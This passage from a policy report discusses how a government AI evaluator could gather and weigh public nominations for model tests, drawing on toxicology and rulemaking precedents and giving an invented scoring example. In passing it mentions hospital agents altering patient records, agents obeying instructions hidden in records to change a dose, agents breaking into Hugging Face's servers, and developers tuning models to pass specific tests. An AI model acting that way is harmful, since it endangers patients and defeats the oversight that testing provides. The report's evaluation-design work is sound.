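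The study can't establish that the conversations caused the changes, because officials may have talked most with people they already agreed with. The measure also records only whether a rule became stricter or looser, so someone who won a valuable exemption in a stricter rule would count as having lost. Because Yackee started with people who commented, the study would have missed anyone who lobbied only in private.

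Businesses accounted for 31 percent of the people who made these contacts, the same share as nonbusiness groups and less than the 39 percent who were state and federal officials. On the withdrawn rules, only four of the 20 people with private contacts came from business. But a single company can block a test if the evaluator needs its permission to examine its model.

Private conversations can also be useful. People who had them were more likely to give officials data or suggest wording for a rule. Yackee warns that banning these contacts, or making agencies record them, might discourage people from sharing information. A public list of nominations would still let lobbyists argue against a test in private, but outsiders would see that someone had proposed it and that the evaluator had turned it down.

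### What an AI evaluator could copy

The toxicology program's short form would work well for AI because agency staff wouldn't have to search a long letter for the main point. A nurse could use it to report that an AI agent in a hospital had changed patients' records when two instructions conflicted. The nomination would name the kind of system, describe the harm and give the reason for concern. It might also suggest a test, such as giving agents conflicting instructions in a mock records system and counting the changes they make to records.

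The evaluator could answer each nomination in a sentence or two. Many entries on the toxicology program's list are that short, such as "No testing - low potential for human exposure". With 50 nominations a year, publishing a reason for each would take little time. People would also write better nominations if they knew which tests the evaluator could run. An NCI official suggested a menu of tests to the toxicology program in 1996, and one of the program's senior scientists agreed that it was a good idea.

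Some nominations should be requests to drop a test. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Process for Preparation of the Report on Carcinogens* lets anyone propose adding a substance to the government's list of cancer hazards, moving it to another category or removing it. Without a similar option, an AI evaluator's agenda would fill up with outdated tests.

The program's timetable would be too slow for AI. Aspartame didn't change between 1991 and 2005, but a developer may replace a model before an evaluator finishes reviewing a nomination. People should therefore nominate a kind of behavior, and the evaluator should design a test for it that can be repeated on each new model. A quick decision on a nomination would be of little use if the test then took two years.

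Toxicologists can apply standard studies to almost any chemical, but for many AI risks someone first has to invent the test. Chemical regulators have a separate channel for new testing methods. EPA's *Identification of New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* (2026) describes how to nominate a method, rather than a substance, for an official list of alternatives to tests on vertebrate animals. The method must be at least as reliable as the animal test. An AI evaluator could likewise accept proposed tests separately and check that each one measures what it is supposed to.

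Publishing nominations is riskier for AI than for chemicals. The name of a suspected carcinogen gives a criminal little help, but a detailed report on getting a model to explain how to make a toxin could serve as instructions. The evaluator could publish the general subject of each nomination and its own decision, while keeping the details confidential. It should also withhold nominators' names, as the toxicology program does.

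Finally, an evaluator may not be able to get what it wants to test. The toxicology program can usually buy a chemical, but an AI developer may refuse access to its model. The published answer should then give the refusal as the reason for not testing, so that people don't mistake a blocked test for a low priority.

### Where outsiders can propose AI tests now

None of the three main evaluators appears to have a standing public form like the toxicology program's. People can suggest tests when CAISI invites comments on a particular subject, as it did with AI agents. The right to petition doesn't help, because it covers only rules and CAISI's tests aren't rules.

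The British institute has come closest. In November 2024 it offered to pay outsiders who proposed and built new tests of dangerous abilities in autonomous AI systems, but the call closed after a few weeks. Outside programmers have also contributed tests to a public collection for Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Anyone, including the institute, can run those tests, but contributing one doesn't put it on the institute's agenda.

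The European Union has formal channels with narrower access. Article 90 of the AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and the Commission may then evaluate the model. Under Article 89, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can file a reasoned complaint that its developer has broken the Act. In November 2025, the Commission also opened an online tool for reporting violations anonymously. A member of the public worried about a risk that doesn't involve a violation would have to persuade the panel to raise it.

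## What the cases share, and a procedure for collecting and weighing input

In the eight cases, officials had usually already chosen the subject. Outsiders could argue over the details of a rule or a list, but seldom over whether the government should look at something else.

| Case | Who took part | What they could affect | What officials weighed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass letters to the EPA | Supporters of advocacy groups and companies, often thousands at a time | The text of draft environmental rules | Distinct arguments; the number of copies had no set weight | Few of the things the letters asked for |
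| Dodd-Frank financial rules | Individuals, mostly with form letters; banks and trade groups, with long technical comments | Details of rules that Congress had ordered or allowed | Technical and legal argument, and possibly who sent it | Final rules shared more wording with richer organizations' comments |
| Forged and disputed comments (FCC and South Coast) | Contractors using stolen names, a student, and a campaign firm's contacts | The repeal of net neutrality; rules on gas heaters | At the FCC, arguments and not numbers, by its chairman's account; at South Coast, unclear | The FCC went ahead with repeal; the South Coast board rejected the rules, perhaps partly because of the emails |
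| White House AI Action Plan | 10,068 published submissions, 93 percent from individuals | A list of steps for federal agencies | Unknown, since the White House published no replies | The plan matched some requests, but nobody can show that the requests caused it |
| CAISI's request on AI agents | More than 930 commenters; the substantial filings came mostly from companies | Voluntary guidelines, and possibly tests | Threats to agents and defenses against them | CAISI published a summary; no known change to its tests |
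| EU code of practice | About 1,000 participants, with separate workshops for model developers | The risks that developers must assess | Written comments, meetings and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk | Large-scale discrimination came off the mandatory list |
| Public ranking of AI risks | 1,000 Americans chosen to resemble the population | OpenAI's plans for evaluations | Votes between pairs of statements | OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more testing, but promised no particular test |
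| Toxicology nominations and petitions for rules | Anyone; in practice mostly federal agencies and businesses | Which substances the government tests and which rules it writes | For nominations, exposure and earlier research; for petitions, often how small the change was | The program tested some nominated substances; agencies granted 22 percent of petitions |

The volume of public input mattered least where officials had to give written reasons, as at the EPA, and may have mattered most on the South Coast board, which only had to vote yes or no. An evaluator's scientists are more like the EPA's staff, but the politicians above them are more like the board, so the evaluator should decide in advance what that volume can affect.

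Companies made most of the technical arguments on finance, toxic air pollution and agent security, and they often met officials privately too. They have similar access to AI evaluators. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, and CAISI has agreements that let it examine models before release. Developers can therefore raise a concern with CAISI at any time, while a union or a patients' group mostly has to wait for a request for comments.

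The influence of public input was easiest to trace where a government body published its position both before and after receiving it. The toxicology program and the EU's drafters did this, but the White House did not.

No government body in the eight cases both asked a representative sample of the public for input and promised to respond to it. A procedure for setting a testing agenda could include both steps and take most of its other parts from methods agencies already use.

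### Why ask before the list is settled

In *Democratizing Rule Development*, the law professors Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies make many of their most important decisions about a rule before they publish a proposal. While an agency is still deciding which problems to address, its officials know the least about them and are the most open to suggestions. Once a proposal is out, the law discourages big changes, because they can force the agency to start over. The duty to answer comments also puts officials on the defensive, and by then the White House has already reviewed the most expensive rules.

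An evaluator's testing agenda has none of these legal complications. But officials who have spent months on a list will probably defend it anyway, and in a voluntary process nothing forces them to reconsider.

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski surveyed 43 federal agencies for ACUS and studied 21 of them more closely through interviews and other research. Many already sought outside views early, through requests for information, listening sessions, focus groups, advisory committees and complaint lines. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, had asked the public what its top priorities should be. But most of these efforts were improvised, and many depended on people volunteering. Agencies did not regularly ask for comments on drafts of their regulatory agendas, which list the rules they plan to write.

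The study shows that early consultation is practical, but not that it produces better decisions. It looked more closely at the agencies whose survey answers seemed most promising, and much of its information came from officials describing their own work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Developing Regulatory Alternatives Through Early Input* recommends that the White House's regulatory office consider collecting data on how well agencies' different approaches work, which suggests that there isn't enough yet. The main reasons for consulting early are the legal pressures against changing course later and the evidence that industry dominated the early contacts on toxic air rules and the Volcker Rule.

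An early invitation can also attract hardly anyone. In the 2018 fiscal year, nearly a third of proposed federal rules received no comments at all, and fewer than 6 percent received more than 100. According to Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, many people don't know an agency is making a decision that affects them, or assume someone else will speak up. Others don't know how to write a comment that officials will find useful. Experienced commenters cite data and build an argument, while newcomers tend to describe their own experiences, and officials may not recognize the evidence in them.

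A Cornell University project called Regulation Room tried to overcome these obstacles for several federal rules. Its staff summarized each proposal in plain language, looked for people who rarely comment, and ran a student-moderated online discussion. Then they summarized the discussion, let participants correct the summary, and filed it as a formal comment. Truck drivers, small trucking companies and travelers with disabilities contributed practical knowledge that helped the agencies. The project covered proposals that agencies had already published, so it is evidence for this kind of outreach but doesn't show what difference the timing makes.

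### Publishing a draft and inviting nominations

An evaluator could begin by publishing a draft testing agenda. For each risk, the draft would state why it is included, roughly what kind of test the evaluator has in mind, and whether anyone else already tests for it. It should also list the risks the evaluator considered but left out, and why. CAISI's request on AI agents ruled out several subjects but did not invite people to challenge those limits. The EU's drafts are the best evidence for this step, because outsiders could see discrimination move down the list and object before the final version.

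Whoever writes the draft still has a large influence on the outcome. The evaluator can reduce that influence by accepting nominations all year, on a short form like the toxicology program's, so that outsiders' ideas can reach the first draft. Officials should also log their meetings with developers and other groups about the agenda, starting before the draft is written. Even the EPA's incomplete logs showed how one-sided its early contacts on toxic air rules were.

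The form should have fields for a kind of behavior, the harm it could cause, and any evidence. Some companies' comments already come close to this. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) mentions a scenario from Docusign, an electronic-signature company, in which an agent makes a $1 million renewal without a human checkpoint. A tester could build a mock contract system and count how often an agent does this. The evaluator also needs a confidential channel, which CAISI's request lacked.

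Richer organizations can present their evidence better, as Carpenter and colleagues found in studying financial rules, so the evaluator's own staff should research promising nominations before experts score them.

The evaluator should also seek out the people most at risk instead of waiting for them to write. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on measuring AI's effects in everyday use, describes a procedure from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In it, the organizers first identify the groups an AI system is most likely to harm, then involve them more closely when the possible harm is greater. For tests of hospital agents, that would mean contacting nurses and patients' groups directly. CAISI addressed its request to "industry, academia, and the security community", in NIST's words, and the organizations with notable filings included no union or consumer group.

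### Grouping copies and checking names

The evaluator could group copies with software, as the EPA does, as long as staff still see anything a sender added. Holm and Goodwin, who work for an advocacy group that wants more public participation in rulemaking, analyzed 88,925 comments on five climate and energy rules. Most of the comments from individuals were copies based on fewer than ten templates. One person added an opening paragraph to a letter supporting a rule on transport emissions. The sender had cycled to work for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas and described how drivers' behavior since the pandemic had made cycling harder. Officials would have missed this first-hand account if software had filed the letter as a copy.

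The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should acknowledge mass comments, answer them briefly and perhaps treat them as a reason for further deliberation. An evaluator could adapt this idea by adding a risk to its public survey whenever, say, 1,000 people with confirmed addresses write about it. Organized groups could use this rule to get risks onto the survey, but they couldn't control how the public ranked them.

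The FCC case supports confirming that commenters agreed to the use of their names, by sending a code to the address on the form and doing follow-up checks on suspicious clusters. If a confidential report describes only a personal experience, a staff member should talk to the sender.

### Separating how much a harm matters from how likely it is

The evaluator would next survey a representative sample of the public on how much each harm matters. To avoid collecting broad wishes, as the American risk-ranking exercise did, the survey should describe each harm briefly, tell people to assume it has happened, and ask how bad it would be compared with the others.

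People should read short, neutral summaries before they answer, because the workshops on health, safety and environmental risks showed that information and discussion can change rankings a lot. In the United States, a survey that collects individual answers is also less likely than a citizen panel to raise a legal problem. According to Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which regulates outside groups that advise the government, may apply when a panel gives an agency advice as a group.

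Experts would then use the technical comments, nominations and confidential reports to estimate how likely each danger is and whether anyone can test for it. Preferably, they would not see the senders' names, since the research on SEC rules suggests that officials may favor certain senders. Each expert should write down an estimate before any discussion. The evaluator should publish the range of estimates as well as the average, since disagreement among experts made a nuclear attack hard to rank in the homeland security workshops.

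### Answering each argument

Finally, the evaluator would publish its agenda with an answer to each distinct argument, grouped as in the EPA's replies and as short as the toxicology program's. In each answer, the evaluator should state whether it adopted the suggestion, rejected it or hasn't decided.

Some standards for good consultation are too easy to meet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI governance, includes a criterion on whether officials have published a summary of public comments "or explanation of how they were handled". The summary for CAISI by Riggs and colleagues would meet that criterion, although its abstract doesn't tell commenters whether anything changed. Because no court will force a voluntary evaluator to reply, the evaluator should promise in the draft to answer every distinct argument by a set date, so that anyone can check whether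 it did.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, an evaluator has to choose among tests for three risks. Risk A is that chatbots slant their answers to political questions. It draws letters from 10,000 people, most of whom send the same one. Risk B is that scammers use AI models to imitate relatives' voices on the phone. It draws 1,500 comments. Risk C is that AI agents working in hospitals obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in patients' records. It draws 12 comments.

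The evaluator scores each test as follows:

priority = public weight × chance that a test changes a decision / cost

The public weight comes from the survey, in which people divide 100 points among the three harms. On average, they give A 50 points, B 20 and C 30, which are shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

Experts estimate the chance that a test changes a decision. Their estimate combines the likelihood of the danger, the likelihood that a test would detect it, and the likelihood that somebody would then act differently. For example, a developer might delay a release, or a hospital might not buy an agent. The experts give A only 2 percent because many researchers have already tested chatbots for political slant, so another test would rarely reveal anything new. Testing for C costs three times as much as testing for A or B because the evaluator has to build a mock hospital system.

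| Risk | Comments | Public weight | Chance of changing a decision | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: political slant | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.010 |
| B: voice scams | 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.020 |
| C: hospital agents, first estimate | 12 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.015 |
| C: after one technical comment | 12 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.025 |

B initially ranks first. But one of the 12 comments on C, from a hospital engineer, gives steps for getting a widely used agent to change a patient's dose. The experts reproduce the attack and raise their estimate from 15 to 25 percent, which moves C into first place. The final order is C, B, A, the reverse of the order by number of comments.

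For A to rank first, its chance would have to exceed 5 percent, because 0.5 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.025. Another 10,000 copies of the letter wouldn't raise that chance, but it might rise if there were evidence that a popular new model slants its answers in a way existing tests miss. This shows people who care about A what kind of information would help their case.

### What the formula hides

The scores look more precise than they are. C ranks above B only if its chance of changing a decision is more than 20 percent. If the experts' estimates of that chance ran from 15 to 35 percent, C's score would run from 0.015 to 0.035, a range that includes B's 0.020. The evaluator should then treat B and C as tied, and might learn more from a small trial of the hospital test than from further debate.

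The formula also ranks tests by value per unit of cost, but an evaluator can't always afford the top-ranked test. With a budget of two units, it could run A and B but not C. With three units, it should run only C, whose total value (0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075) is more than double that of A and B together (0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030).

A single public weight treats very different harms as measurable on one scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI risks include economic losses, physical injury, loss of trust and violations of rights, and that there is little research on whether traditional methods of adding up risks work for them. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Under the formula, a cheap test for a moderate harm can outrank an expensive test for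 a terrible one, which many people would reject for weapons that could kill thousands. An evaluator could accommodate this objection by always testing for a few risks, as the EU's code requires developers to do with four, and using the formula to allocate the rest of the budget.

Averages can hide the views of the people who face most of the danger. C's weight of 30 points could mean that everybody gave it 30, or that three people in ten gave it all 100 and everyone else gave it none. Those three in ten might be patients with long-term illnesses. The evaluator should publish how the answers varied and survey the groups most at risk separately.

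How the list divides risks also affects their scores. If the survey had divided A into slant toward the left and slant toward the right, and people had split their 50 points evenly, each half would have scored 0.005, although one test could cover both. The evaluator can check for this by showing some respondents a combined version and others a divided one. The formula would also count a risk's likelihood twice if people gave the risk more points because they thought it likely.

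Because of these problems, officials shouldn't apply the ranking automatically. They may have good reasons to depart from it. For example, a test might also reveal a second danger. But they should publish the reason each time. Otherwise the formula could make a decision look objective when officials had made it on other grounds.

### What a published agenda gives away

The largest developers already have a good idea of what the government is interested in, since some work with CAISI and some saw a draft of the White House's framework. Keeping the agenda secret so that developers can't prepare for the tests would mainly keep it from smaller developers, outside researchers and the public.

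The tests are also partly meant to get developers to prepare. If a developer learns that the government will test whether its model helps people make toxic chemicals, and trains the model not to, the public is safer. But a developer could train a model to pass particular questions while it remains unsafe on others, so the evaluator should publish only the names of the risk areas and change its questions often.

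A harder problem is that criminals could read the agenda and the rejected nominations to find out which dangers the government isn't testing for. That might suggest where to try an attack, though it wouldn't show that a model is weak in those areas, because developers run their own tests and have their own safeguards. The evaluator could announce that it keeps a fixed share of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for tests it doesn't disclose, so that nobody could be sure an area missing from the agenda was untested.

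The public would have no say over the undisclosed fifth, so legislators or independent reviewers with security clearance should check it. Sometimes even naming a risk, such as a particular pathogen, reveals too much. In that case the evaluator can publish a broader category and reply privately to the person who raised the risk. These limits make the procedure weaker for the most sensitive biology and cyber tests, but they don't justify secrecy about tests for manipulation, discrimination or agents that ignore instructions.

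### Expertise on both sides

The procedure doesn't ask the public to estimate probabilities, which partly answers the objection that people know too little about AI. They still have to understand a harm to judge how much it matters, and people surveyed about AI agents could undervalue an unfamiliar danger, as those polled in the 1980s did with global warming. Summaries help, and critics of the agenda could review them before the survey to keep them from favoring the staff's priorities.

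Ordinary people can also know facts that experts don't. Holm and Goodwin describe the stories people tell about their own lives and communities as a distinct form of argument that courts and agencies mostly ignore in favor of technical analysis. An evaluator can use a nurse's story about a hospital agent's failure to decide what to test. The story doesn't establish how often such agents fail, but a test can measure that.

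Experts have blind spots too. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) cites research in which different groups of people identified and rated risks very differently. It adds that ranking risks depends heavily on interpretation, because harms such as human rights violations are hard to quantify. A panel of only security researchers might see little to test in a chatbot that makes lonely people more dependent on it. The toxicology program's focus on cancer raised a similar worry.

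Money is another source of bias. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and some others sell security products. The evaluator needs their evidence but could exclude them from the scoring panel. The EU similarly required the chairs of its code to have no financial interests at stake. Depending on the risks, the panel could also include a nurse, a fraud investigator or a teacher.

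The evaluator can compare its experts' estimates with what happens. If they gave 20 tests a 10 percent chance each of changing a decision, about two should have done so. A single year's results would be weak evidence, since even with accurate estimates there is a 12 percent chance that none of the 20 would change a decision (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). After several years, the evaluator could see whether a panel was consistently too optimistic about the tests it favored.

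### Keeping up with new models

NIST published CAISI's request for input on AI agents on 8 January, and CAISI's summary followed about four months later, on 18 May. An evaluator that waited that long before testing anything would often be too late.

The evaluator could keep testing new models against the current agenda while consulting on next year's. If the comment period and the survey ran at the same time for 30 days, followed by three weeks for the experts and three weeks to write the answers, the cycle would take 72 days. The evaluator could run it once a year and accept nominations in between.

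An emergency would need a faster procedure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, an evaluator could have added a test for coordinated attacks within days and invited comments on it afterward. To stop this from becoming the normal way to change the agenda, each emergency test could expire after six months unless it had gone through the full procedure.

Short deadlines favor organizations with full-time staff, as civil society groups found in the EU's process. Publishing the dates a year ahead and keeping the draft to a few pages would help small groups more than a long comment period on a document they don't have time to finish.

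Language models could save time as well. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* started with scenarios and policy measures that laypeople had evaluated, and used language models to evaluate many more. This might help an evaluator find scenarios for its survey, but it shouldn't replace the survey, because the DOCKET project found that models' criticisms of rules mostly differed from people's.

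### Concerns that no model test can address

Many of the concerns people raise won't fit on a testing agenda. They include the copyright complaints that IFP found in most of the Action Plan submissions, and calls to protect jobs or stop companies from racing each other.

An evaluator should send concerns outside its job to a body that can act on them, as the toxicology program did when it referred a union's nomination to the EPA, and publish where it sent them. Copyright complaints could go to the Copyright Office and the relevant committees of Congress, and concerns about layoffs to the Labor Department. The evaluator can't make another agency respond, but it can report each year which referrals got an answer. It should also explain in its own answer that the concern is outside its job, so that people don't think its scientists judged it unimportant.

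Some harms can be measured only after people have used a system for a while. An hour-long laboratory test can't show whether a chatbot makes a teenager more isolated over a year. Researchers could find out by following users over time, with their consent, and comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots. *Reality Check* argues for more evaluation under real conditions, and for involving the public in the measurements, partly because this can reveal new risks and gradual declines in performance.

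People could also report problems as they find them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic control of AI depends on people being able to influence a system's design and to raise problems together after its release. Developers can't fully understand how a system behaves in the world without hearing from its users. An evaluator could collect these reports in a database and look for patterns, as some agencies could already do with public complaints.

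A count of reports would be hard to interpret. If 300 people report that one chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and 30 report the same of another, the first may have ten times as many users. The evaluator would need usage figures from the developers to calculate a rate, and even then some users would be more likely to complain than others. Reports are more useful for finding problems than for measuring them. When many unconnected people describe the same failure, and staff can reproduce it, the evaluator has a good candidate for the next draft of its testing agenda.
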